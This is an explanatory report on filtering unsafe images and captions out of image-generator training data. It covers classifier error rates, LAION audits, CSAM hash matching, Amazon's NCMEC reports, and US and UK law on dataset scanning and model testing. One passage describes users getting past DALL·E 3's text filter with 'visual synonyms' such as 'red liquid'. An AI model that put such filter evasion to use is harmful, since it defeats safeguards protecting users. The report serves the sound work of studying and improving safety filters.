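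Part of the problem was that OpenAI had labelled each generated picture by whether its prompt was unsafe, and an unsafe prompt can produce a harmless picture. The company cleaned up the labels with a Microsoft image-scoring service, choosing the cut-off score by checking 1,024 pictures by hand. With cleaner labels and better training settings, the classifier caught 31 of the 64.

The engineers then took about 100,000 harmless pictures and pasted a racy one over a fifth of each. They also pasted harmless pictures into copies of the same images so that the classifier wouldn't learn to spot pasted rectangles. This raised the count to 41. Scoring three overlapping crops of each picture and keeping the highest score raised it to 50. On a different test set, the first version of the classifier wrongly flagged 22.3% of harmless images, and the last version wrongly flagged 10.4%. At that rate, filtering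 a training dataset could still remove many millions of harmless pictures.

### An invented dataset of a billion images

Recall is the share of unsafe images that a filter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless images that it removes. Precision is the share of removed images that are unsafe. A filter can have high recall and a low false-positive rate but still have poor precision if unsafe images are rare.

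A hypothetical dataset has one billion images, of which 3%, or 30 million, are explicit. A filter with 95% recall removes 28.5 million of them and leaves 1.5 million. Its false-positive rate is 2%, so it also removes 19.4 million of the 970 million harmless images. The table adds the same dataset with a stricter threshold, and a cleaner dataset with the original threshold. All of the figures are invented.

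| | Original example | Stricter threshold | Cleaner dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit images at the start | 30 million | 30 million | 3 million |
| Recall | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| Explicit images left | 1.5 million | 0.3 million | 0.15 million |
| Harmless images removed | 19.4 million | 77.6 million | 19.9 million |
| Precision | 59% | 28% | 13% |

The stricter threshold catches another 1.2 million explicit images but also removes another 58 million harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the model is for and which harmless images are removed. The filter removes those that look most like explicit images, such as the breastfeeding photograph and the swimwear advertisements, rather than a random sample, which a developer with a billion images would hardly miss.

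For the same reason, the share of images a filter flags can differ from the share that is explicit. In the original example, the filter flags 47.9 million images, or 4.8% of the dataset, although only 3% are explicit. In the cleaner dataset, it flags 2.3% although only 0.3% are explicit, an overestimate of almost eight times. LAION's figure of 3% for LAION-5B is also the share that a classifier flagged. It could be too high or too low, and the overall accuracy of 96.1% doesn't show which, because it doesn't separate false positives from false negatives.

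Birhane and colleagues argue that dataset builders should publish the raw scores from several detectors, explain what each threshold removes, and let users choose the threshold. A developer whose model illustrates children's stories could then filter more strictly than one whose model makes stock photographs. This approach is sensible for developers who will take the trouble to choose, but others will probably keep the default, so the builder's recommended threshold still matters.

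### Filters for captions

A text filter needs only the caption, so a dataset builder can run it before downloading any images. The crudest kind removes every image whose caption contains a word on a forbidden list. If the list includes "adult", the filter removes an image captioned "Adult bicycle helmet" but keeps an explicit photograph captioned "DSC_0412".

Like an image classifier, a text classifier learns from labelled examples. People label sentences as hateful or harmless, and the model learns to score new ones. Unlike a word list, it can take account of the rest of the sentence, but it depends on the labellers' judgement and the language of the examples. The hate-speech detector that Birhane and colleagues used on LAION's English captions also supports Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, but these make up only about a sixth of LAION's non-English pairs.

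People can also get around text filters by choosing other words. OpenAI found that users who wanted DALL·E 3 to draw blood could ask for "red liquid" instead. It calls such phrases visual synonyms and cites them as a reason to use several layers of filtering. Web captions often leave out what matters most in a picture, though rarely to fool a filter.

Images can also contain hateful text. Birhane and colleagues noticed that a great many of LAION's images were screenshots. If a screenshot shows an abusive post and its alt-text is "screenshot", a caption filter will miss it, and so will an image classifier trained only to detect nudity.

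### How OpenAI built the filter for DALL·E 2

In 2022, OpenAI described how it filtered the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2, in detail that few developers have matched. It trained the model on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet, and built its own image classifiers to remove graphic violence and sexual content before training.

OpenAI first wrote a specification of what each category included. Staff then gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples per category, far too few to cover everything such a large dataset might contain. To find more examples, OpenAI used active learning, in which the current version of a classifier helps select the pictures that people label next. The company used one method to reduce false positives and another to reduce false negatives.

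The first targeted false positives. OpenAI set the threshold so low that the classifier flagged nearly all the unsafe images and an even larger number of harmless ones, and had people label what it flagged. The labels therefore taught the classifier about images it tended to get wrong, and the labellers saw fewer disturbing images. But this method can't find unsafe images that the classifier misses, because people label only what it flags.

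To find unsafe images that the classifier missed, OpenAI used the unsafe images it already had. It trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each time holding back a different part of the labelled data, and noted which held-back unsafe images the classifier tended to pass as safe. A program then searched the unlabelled dataset for similar images, and people labelled the results. If the classifier kept missing, say, violent scenes in dim light, the search would find more dim scenes, both violent and harmless. With enough computers, the training and searching took minutes.

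Finally, OpenAI ran the finished classifiers over the whole dataset, with thresholds that favored recall over precision. The company reasoned that it could later train the model on images it had wrongly removed, whereas making a model forget something is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset's hundreds of millions of images, or at least 10 million.

OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed images didn't violate its policy, so precision was below 50%, lower than in the original invented example. The company considered the loss of data acceptable but hoped that better filters would let it recover some of the images. It didn't publish the classifiers' recall, so outsiders can't estimate how much unsafe material remained.

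With strict thresholds, the filters also removed more pictures captioned "woman" than "man". For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly important kinds, such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. OpenAI says it did this to enlarge the training set and to lose fewer pictures of women. The definition of what a filter should detect may therefore matter as much as its threshold. For example, pictures of people in bikinis are borderline cases for a "sexual content" classifier, but mostly not for one that detects only graphic sexual acts.

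### What the first audit of LAION-400M found

LAION-400M's builders tagged sexual images instead of removing them, and estimated that less than 1% of the dataset was NSFW. Weeks after the release, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (*Multimodal datasets*, 2021) entered nonsexual words into LAION's own search tool. "Big", "Asian", "Aunty" and "Abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) all returned pictures that clearly came from pornographic websites. The results for searches like these included scenes of rape and doctored pictures of female celebrities.

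The search tool used CLIP to pick the results, so the researchers recognised that the tool might be at fault and checked the dataset's text directly. They found all the captions containing "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "Nun" or "Latina". For each word, they counted how many pairs also had one of seven suspicious terms, such as "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult", in the caption or the image's address. They then looked up how LAION had tagged those pairs.

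| Word in caption | Pairs found | With a suspicious term | Of these, tagged NSFW by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 (1.4%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 (9.9%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 (8.6%) |

LAION had tagged 9,327 of the suspicious "Desi" pairs as "UNLIKELY" to be NSFW. Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the tag was unreliable.

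The word list can mark harmless text as suspicious, such as "adult nun costume" or a recipe for something hot. If the check also matched parts of words, it counted every image address containing "photo", because "photo" contains "hot". The researchers described string matching as much too simple for real filtering. They had also chosen three words that had kept returning pornography in searches, so the percentages don't apply to the dataset as a whole.

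The count also can't show whether the word list or LAION's tag was wrong about a given pair, because it compares words with tags and leaves out the pictures. The searches are better evidence because the researchers looked at the pictures. The searches show that LAION-400M contained pornography and rape imagery and that innocent words about women were enough to find it, but they don't show how much of it there was.

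Birhane and colleagues also found many harmless pictures with offensive text, like the woman at the bus stop. They pointed to Google's earlier Conceptual Captions dataset, whose builders had filtered images and captions separately and then used an image-recognition model to check that the two matched. The image filters, which included pornography detectors, discarded more than 65% of the candidates, and the matching step discarded 60% of the pairs that reached it. This shows how much data a careful builder was willing to discard, although much of it was removed for reasons unrelated to safety.

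### Hateful captions in LAION-2B-en

In 2023 Birhane, Prabhu and three other researchers compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, to see whether the larger dataset had a larger share of harmful content. This time they examined the captions with a trained classifier, pysentimiento, instead of a word list. It gives each text three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. "Targeted" means aimed at a specific group of people.

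Birhane and colleagues drew 100,000 captions from each of the files that make up the two datasets, 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. They defined the Hate Content Rate at a threshold t as

HCR(t) = 100 × (number of captions that score above t) / (number of captions in the sample)

The broadest version of the rate includes a caption if any of the caption's three scores is above the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en. LAION-2B-en, the larger dataset, also had the higher rate at the other thresholds.

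The paper's headline figure, an increase of about 12%, is cautious because it compares the top of the likely range for LAION-400M with the bottom of the range for LAION-2B-en. The central estimates differ by 15%, or about 46 more captions in every 100,000. In a press release about an earlier version of the paper, the Mozilla Foundation (2023) wrongly stated that the larger dataset contained 12% more instances of hateful content. The 12% is the increase in the rate, while the number of instances rose more than sixfold, to about 8 million, mainly because LAION-2B-en has over five times as many captions.

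Mozilla also quoted Birhane as saying that scale "only degrades the datasets further". The comparison doesn't show that, because the datasets differed in more than size. LAION used a looser CLIP threshold for the larger dataset, which let in captions that fit their pictures less well. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation, and suggest that LAION may also have drawn on poorer parts of Common Crawl as it expanded. Someone could test the effect of size by building a small and a large dataset from the same crawl with the same filters.

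False positives from the detector could also account for much of the total, since the rates are as low as 0.3%. If pysentimiento wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 500, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.2%. One of the paper's examples, a headline claiming that President Biden's spending will go to illegal immigrants, scored 0.902 for hatefulness. Many readers would find it hostile, but others would see an ordinary political complaint. The researchers knew of no tests of how pysentimiento handles different varieties of English or specific topics, and they encouraged others to repeat the comparison with other detectors.

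The choice of method can change such estimates heavily. The 2021 audit cites a study of Common Crawl by Luccioni and Viviano that estimated that 4% to 5.2% of pages contained hate speech, or almost 18% when they counted every page with any phrase from a list. Those figures are for web pages, not captions, so they don't contradict the 0.3%. But they suggest using a Hate Content Rate to compare datasets under one detector, not to measure how much hatred they contain. The detector's mistakes matter less in a comparison if it makes them equally often in both datasets.

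LAION's NSFW score comes from the image alone, so Birhane and colleagues checked the captions of pictures that passed the filter. Of the pictures that scored below LAION's threshold of 0.5, and so passed, 0.24% had a caption that pysentimiento rated as probably hateful, compared with 6.25% of those above it. Removing the unsafe pictures therefore also removes some hateful captions.

But far more pictures pass than fail. Suppose the image filter flags 3% of a million pairs. At these rates, the 30,000 flagged pictures would have about 1,900 hateful captions and the 970,000 that pass would have about 2,300, so more than half of the hateful captions would stay in the dataset. Birhane and colleagues also read some of the captions that stayed in and found extremely toxic ones, including text about sexual violence against women, paired with inoffensive pictures. They recommend using image and text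 filters together. Most of the objections to the Hate Content Rate don't affect this conclusion, since it doesn't depend on the exact number of hateful captions.

### Errors that differ between groups

A filter can remove more pictures of one group than another because the web contains more explicit pictures of that group, or because the classifier more often mistakes the group's harmless pictures for explicit ones. OpenAI thought both might explain why its filters had removed so many pictures of women.

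An audit can test whether a classifier wrongly flags one group more often than another by running it only on harmless pictures. Auditors might collect photographs of men and women in similar clothes and settings, have several people confirm that none is explicit, and run the classifier on them. Suppose it flags 1% of the photographs of men and 3% of those of women. Explicit content can't explain that gap, because none of the pictures contain any. The auditors would then repeat the test with explicit pictures, since the classifier could also miss more of them for some groups.

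Auditors need a definition of nudity to check a filter against. If that definition counts a bare chest as nudity for women but not for men, a classifier that follows it perfectly will treat similar holiday pictures of women and men differently. This bias won't show up in the classifier's error rates, because they are measured against the same definition.

Birhane and colleagues cite Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who found that classifiers trained on standard hate-speech datasets labelled tweets in African-American English as abusive substantially more often than other tweets. A caption filter with this fault would remove some harmless writing by the people it was meant to protect. It would also inflate the Hate Content Rate of datasets that contained more African-American English.

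Developers rarely publish comparable figures for image classifiers. OpenAI's results tables for the DALL·E 3 output classifier cover whole test sets, with no breakdown by the gender or skin colour of the people pictured. Classifiers for child abuse images have been especially opaque, according to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Platforms need these classifiers because hash matching finds only copies of files that someone has already identified. But platforms have had to rely on a handful of products whose makers disclosed little about how well they work. In November, however, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its own child abuse image classifier, with a section on how it performs across demographic groups.

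### Filtering in the system cards of 2025 and 2026

Recent system cards and model cards contain much less about training data than OpenAI's 2022 account. Google's card for Imagen 4, from May 2025, is one of the fuller ones. Google removed "unsafe, violent, or low-quality images" and separately filtered the captions for unsafe text and personal information. It also had its Gemini models write new captions. If these replaced the web's own captions, insulting alt-text would not have reached the model, but Google doesn't say whether they did. It also doesn't report thresholds, error rates or amounts removed.

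Google discloses less about its newer image generators. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* does not describe data processing and refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the general model on which the image generator is based. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* likewise refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers both generators, states that data processing included safety filtering, which "may" involve removing content that is pornographic, violent or illegal under child abuse laws. Read literally, this means that Google filtered the data for safety but did not necessarily remove any of these kinds of content.

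OpenAI also says less about its filters than it used to. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI said it filtered its image-generation datasets for graphic sexual material and child abuse images. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI says it uses safety classifiers to "help prevent or reduce" harmful or sensitive content in the training data. It doesn't define "sensitive" or describe the classifiers.

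The Images 2.5 card has far more on what happens after training. OpenAI checks the user's request before the model starts, checks any pictures that the user supplies, and checks the finished image before showing it. To test these layers, the company wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images:

| Prompts | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
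| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |

These figures are for the stronger of the two models in the release. The system relied on blocking for nearly nine in ten sexual prompts, whereas most of the hateful and violent prompts led to a safe image. The samples may be small, since the percentages for sexual prompts would fit a test of just 193 prompts, with one unsafe image getting through compared with four for ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that none of the differences from the older system in unsafe images shown is statistically significant.

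The test covers the whole system, so it can't show what the training-data filter contributed. OpenAI could measure that by training one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then comparing them with the other safeguards switched off. It ran a similar comparison in 2022 with an earlier generator called GLIDE, and the model trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit and graphic content.

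## Child abuse images in training data

OpenAI improved its filters for DALL·E 2 by having people label pictures. Most dataset builders can't do this for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because possessing it is a crime in most countries, even for research. For the same reason, an auditor can't lawfully open any pictures flagged as CSAM to count how many were wrongly flagged, as they could with a few hundred pictures flagged as pornography.

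When a dataset is a list of links, anyone who runs the download script may unknowingly download illegal images. They can't look through the files to check, and sending a suspect image to a colleague for a second opinion may be another offence.

Dataset builders therefore depend on a few organisations whose analysts examine such images. The US Congress established the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) to receive reports of abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) also identify abuse images. These organisations can share hashes of the images instead of the images themselves.

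### Exact and perceptual hash matching

Once analysts confirm that an image shows abuse, they add its hash to a list. A dataset builder hashes their own files and uses a program to check those hashes against the list, so nobody has to open a picture.

An exact hash such as MD5 matches only identical files. A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar hashes. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the best-known example.

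In a made-up system with 16-digit perceptual hashes, the photograph of the customer with the red touring bike might have the hash 1011001011100001, and a compressed copy might have 1011001011100101. These hashes differ in one position, whereas the hash of an unrelated picture would differ in about eight. The program counts the differences and reports a match if there are, say, two or fewer.

A looser limit catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. Suppose a dataset of a billion images contains 1,000 known abuse images, and the program wrongly matches one harmless picture in 10,000. It will report about 100,000 false matches, so at most one match in a hundred will be real.

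Neither kind of hash can find an abuse image that no analyst has seen, because there is nothing on the list to compare it with. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) acknowledges this limit in a scanner that border officers use on travellers' phones, which detects only images already in a police database.

A classifier can flag new images by their appearance, but it makes more mistakes than hash matching, and someone with the legal authority to view the images has to check its results. Even so, Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, finalised rules in November 2026 that would require large platforms, but not dataset builders, to detect abuse images that have no hash yet. The rules cover only content that users share publicly. They would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them, according to Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning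 out of new child safety rules*.

### The Stanford report on LAION-5B

LAION tried to filter out illegal content before it released LAION-5B, but the filters missed some child sexual abuse material (CSAM). David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found it using exact and perceptual hash matching along with classifiers, and published the results in December 2023 in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

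The researchers did not view any abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) confirmed them where possible. The report counted 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations had validated 1,008 of them. Thiel also found many previously unknown candidates that outside parties then verified, so hash lists alone would have missed some of the images.

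The 1,008 validated entries are about one in every 5.8 million pairs in the dataset. The law makes no exception for small shares, and each picture records the abuse of a real child.

LAION took its datasets down on 19 December 2023 and said the removal was temporary. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) pointed out that European data protection law required the abuse images to be deleted immediately.

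LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg the day before publication, although Stanford had known about them for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the organisation responsible before the press, and an earlier warning would have let LAION withdraw the dataset sooner. In the researchers' defence, they had reported the images' URLs to NCMEC and C3P, which could try to get the images themselves removed from the web.

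### Re-LAION-5B

LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. The IWF and C3P had supplied lists with more than 16 million hashes of images and links, and Thiel had supplied others. LAION compared these with the hashes it had calculated in early 2023 and removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 validated entries, without opening any of them.

As a precaution, LAION also removed pairs that its automatic filters flagged as suspicious, bringing the total removed to about 65 million, or roughly 29,000 for every matching link. A stricter version leaves out 176 million pairs, including most of the pornography. Researchers who want either version must state their affiliation and agree to use it only for research.

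The campaign group Human Rights Watch had separately reported 399 links to pictures that were legal but might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them but removed every link that matched the group's list.

LAION describes 2,236 as a strict upper bound on the links to suspected abuse images known to its partners, since many of the links are probably dead, and cites the figure to reject claims of many thousands. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence. LAION matched exact hashes, so it could have missed a compressed copy of a known image, and lists of known images can't show how many unknown ones remain. LAION also doesn't explain why it found fewer matches than the 3,226 entries Thiel suspected. Some of Thiel's entries may have been false alarms, but others may be images that LAION's method missed.

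The estimate of dead links is also uncertain. LAION subtracts Stanford's 1,008 from its own 2,236 and concludes that the remaining 1,228 links very likely no longer worked. But Stanford's partners confirmed matches only where they could, so an unconfirmed entry might still have had a working link.

The evidence does support LAION's more modest conclusion that the best available filters could not guarantee protection by themselves. LAION advised anyone who builds a dataset from the web to get hash lists from child protection organisations. Cleaning the dataset did not take the abuse images off the web, and LAION found it worrying that about 1,000 links already known to these organisations still worked more than a year after it had assembled the dataset.

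### Old copies and trained models

Old copies of LAION-5B may still contain abuse images whose links have since stopped working. Owners of these copies can use Re-LAION-5B to clean them, but only if they hear about the problem and decide to act.

LAION checked Re-LAION-5B against lists from July 2024, so the dataset may contain abuse images that analysts identified later. Someone would have to repeat the check with newer lists to find them.

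Cleaning LAION-5B does not change models already trained on it, so Thiel's report also includes recommendations for altering those models and for websites that host them. Retraining a model on cleaned data may not make it safe either, because the model may still be able to combine innocent concepts into an abusive picture.

The United Kingdom has created an offence of making, possessing or supplying a child abuse image generator, meaning a tool made or adapted to create such images. The offence was not yet in force when the law passed. The UK government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, so a general image generator should not be illegal just because a crawler accidentally collected a few abuse images in its training data.

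### Amazon's reports to NCMEC

In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The headline said that AI-generated images of child abuse were flooding the internet. About 380,000 of the 485,000 reports came from Amazon.

The true explanation became public on 29 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026), Amazon had found the material in data gathered to improve its AI models and had removed it before training. All 380,000 reports were hash matches with known images, and Amazon said none involved AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn pointed out the same day, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, that at least 78% of the "AI-related" reports therefore did not involve AI-generated abuse images.

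Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied how companies report such material, traced the misunderstanding to NCMEC's reporting form, which has a single checkbox for "Generative AI". A company may tick it because a user generated an abuse image, typed a request for one or uploaded a known image as part of a prompt. Amazon ticked it because the company had found known images in training data. The form also has a free-text box, but a company that files more than 2,000 reports a day, as Amazon did, probably files them automatically.

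Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, repeated the mistake when they introduced a bill to encourage AI developers to scan their training data. *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Office of Senator Cornyn, 2025) cites NCMEC's figures as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. Most of the reports came from a company that was already scanning its training data.

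Pfefferkorn concludes that there never was a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM, and an NCMEC official told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon had sent very few AI-related reports. But even without Amazon's, there were about 105,000 such reports in six months, including 75,000 from OpenAI. That is more than the total for all of 2024, which probably included reports from Amazon. Reports from other sources therefore did increase, but the checkbox doesn't show how many involved generated images.

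Counts by analysts who look at the images are better evidence, and they show a clear rise. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It also found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (*IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*).

### False matches and missing sources

Amazon's 380,000 reports are also an unreliable count of the abuse images in its training data. The company told journalists that it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced a high percentage of false positives. The number of real abuse images could therefore be much lower, but Amazon didn't give the percentage. Pfefferkorn reports that NCMEC learned of the false positives only about a week before Bloomberg published its article, and was very frustrated.

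A loose threshold makes sense for deciding what to leave out of a training set, but a false report wastes the time of people who could be looking for a child in danger. Amazon could have kept the loose threshold for removal and used a stricter one for reporting, or told NCMEC from the start how to interpret the reports.

Even the correct matches were of little use to the police, because Amazon didn't say where the files had come from. NCMEC called the reports "inactionable", according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. The NCMEC official in charge of the reporting system said other companies' AI-related reports had included information NCMEC could pass on to law enforcement. NCMEC counted more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority from Amazon.

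Amazon replied that the data came from third parties, so it didn't have the information needed to make a report actionable. It had told NCMEC this in 2024, when it set up a channel to keep these reports separate from its more useful ones. The company also said it wasn't aware of any case of its models generating CSAM.

This may explain the missing sources, which dataset builders often discard, but it doesn't explain everything else that was missing. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file nor its hash, and that Amazon chose not to give details. Amazon must have had some kind of hash to make the match. NCMEC also said it was in the early stages of modernising its reporting system over several years, partly to allow clearer reports. It warned that a better form would help only if companies filled it in properly.

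### Legal protection for scanning datasets

The law can make it safer for developers not to scan their data for child abuse images. A developer that scans learns that its data may hold illegal images and then has to delete and report them without mishandling them, while one that never scans can say it didn't know what was there. Supporters of a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they follow certain procedures, want to remove this incentive.

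Cornyn and Kim's bill, the U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting child abuse images in datasets that crawlers collected. Courts would have to dismiss claims against developers and data collectors over work that followed the framework, except in cases of intentional misconduct, malice, recklessness or gross negligence.

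Amazon and LAION both scanned their data without such a law, which suggests that it isn't essential for organisations with good lawyers or willing partners. A university group or a small company may find the legal risk harder to accept. But the bill might not help the university group, because it protects people who make an AI system commercially available or specialise in preparing training data. An independent auditor like Thiel may do neither.

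The bill also offers a narrower kind of protection than its sponsors' description suggests. They say that companies acting in good faith should not be "legally punished" for handling abuse images by accident. But the bill rules out any "cause of action", a term that usually refers to civil lawsuits, and doesn't mention prosecution, so it might not reassure a developer worried about criminal charges for possession.

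A safe harbour could also take rights away from victims. If a developer followed the framework but stored flagged files on a badly secured server, and someone copied them, a victim would have to prove recklessness or gross negligence rather than ordinary carelessness. NIST could reduce this problem by including strict storage rules in the framework, since a developer who broke them would not be following it.

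The bill wouldn't require anyone to scan, and it doesn't specify what a report must contain. A framework that didn't require hashes and sources could lead to more reports like Amazon's. A scan would find mainly known images, so a developer still couldn't truthfully describe a scanned dataset as free of CSAM.

The Senate has taken no recorded action on the bill since referring it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. PolicySoup's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* also listed the bill as in committee in July 2026. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

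### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

British lawmakers have addressed a related problem with finished models. Testing whether a generator can produce CSAM requires trying to make it do so, which creates an illegal image if the attempt succeeds. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says this prevents companies from testing, or exposes them to serious legal risk. As a result, developers can't check whether their safeguards work.

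The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister authorise testers and give them a defence to a list of offences, including possessing indecent photographs of children. The UK government wants to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF, according to its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

| | PROACTIV AI Data Act | UK testing defence |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | scanning crawled training data | testing what a model can generate |
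| Who qualifies | developers and data collectors who follow NIST's framework | people whom a minister authorises |
| Protection | against lawsuits | against criminal liability for listed offences |
| Status in late 2026 | in a Senate committee | power in force since 29 June 2026, but the defence needs further regulations |

The main objection to authorised testing is that it lets people create the material it is meant to prevent. Images could leak, and the work could distress the people who do it. A group of experts is to address both risks, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025). The Act also lets the minister attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it, and make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions.

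Other critics think the law does too little. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* mentions campaigners who wanted the government to go further. The defence permits testing but does not require developers to test a model before releasing it.

Nobody can rely on the defence yet, either. The minister first has to write regulations and Parliament has to approve them, and no regulations seem to have followed so far.

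The Act doesn't mention scanning datasets. The definition allows activity "in connection with" testing a model, and an authorised tester might argue that this includes examining the model's training data. That argument would not help someone who wanted to check a dataset before training. A British university that wanted to repeat Thiel's audit would probably still have to work with hashes and leave viewing the images to outside analysts.

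## How unsafe training images affect what a model generates

Dataset builders have to remove child abuse images regardless of how they affect a model. Most pornography and gore is legal, so the case for removing it rests largely on whether it changes what the model generates. For years, most of the evidence came from comparing finished models that differed in many ways. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) instead trained the same text-to-image model on datasets that differed in size and in how many unsafe images they contained.

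They describe each dataset by its contamination rate,

p = U / N

where N is the number of images in the dataset and U is the number that a stated classifier labels unsafe. A dataset of 8 million images with 96,000 unsafe ones has a contamination rate of 1.2%. If a dataset of 1 million contains the same 96,000 images, its rate is 9.6%. Suppose the number of unsafe images is what affects a model. Then models trained on these two datasets should generate unsafe pictures equally often. If the share matters instead, the model trained on the smaller dataset should do so more often. A third dataset, with U at zero, shows how much unsafe output remains once a filter has removed everything it can find.

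### Seven datasets and 10,000 prompts

Friedrich and colleagues combined three public collections into a dataset of 7.9 million images. Other AI models had generated all of the pictures: FLUX made most of them and Midjourney the rest. LlavaGuard, a safety classifier, labelled 96,000 of them unsafe. The researchers then removed unsafe images, added copies of them or drew smaller samples, which gave them seven datasets:

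| Images | Contamination rate | Unsafe images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million (the original) | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000, with repeats | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000, with repeats | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

The model, PRX-1.2B, has an image generator with 1.2 billion parameters and a text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers that guide the generator. The researchers trained the generator from scratch and used an existing encoder, T5-Gemma, unchanged. Each training run had 100,000 steps of 256 images, or 25.6 million images counting repeats. The model therefore saw each image about three times when trained on the largest datasets and about 256 times when trained on the smallest.

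Each finished model generated a picture for each of 10,000 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were adversarial, meant to produce an unsafe picture, with 1,000 for each of LlavaGuard's nine categories. Many of the adversarial prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and the pictures they make with them, so they resemble what users really ask for. Four classifiers judged the pictures: LlavaGuard, LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. The percentages in the table are LlavaGuard's.

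Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX and provided computing for the study. The other authors work at the Technical University of Darmstadt and German research institutes. Black Forest Labs says in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it filters nude and pornographic material out of its pretraining data and adds further safeguards later, so it would welcome a finding that filtering helps but isn't enough. Four of the five authors also helped create LlavaGuard. They have released their models, images and labels to researchers who apply for access, so others can check the results.

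### Share, number and repetition

At full size, raising the contamination rate from 0% to 1.2% added 4 percentage points of unsafe output. Going from 1.2% to 5% added another 5 points, and going from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve to the seven results, with both p and the unsafe output q in percent:

q = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

On this curve, 16.6% of generated images are unsafe when none of the training images are. The rate rises to 21.9% when 1.2% of the training images are unsafe, and approaches 27.2% as that share grows. If the curve is right, a filter that halves a very high share of unsafe training images achieves little, and most of the benefit comes from removing the last unsafe images, when they make up about 1% of the training data.

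The curve's good fit is weak evidence for it, because the curve has four adjustable parameters and the seven datasets have only four different contamination rates. A dataset added later, with a contamination rate of 0.6%, is a fairer test. The curve predicts 3.3 points more unsafe output for this dataset than for the clean one, and the measured difference was 2.7. The curve's 27% ceiling is less believable, because no tested dataset had a rate above 9.6%, and a model trained only on violent and sexual images would surely exceed 27%.

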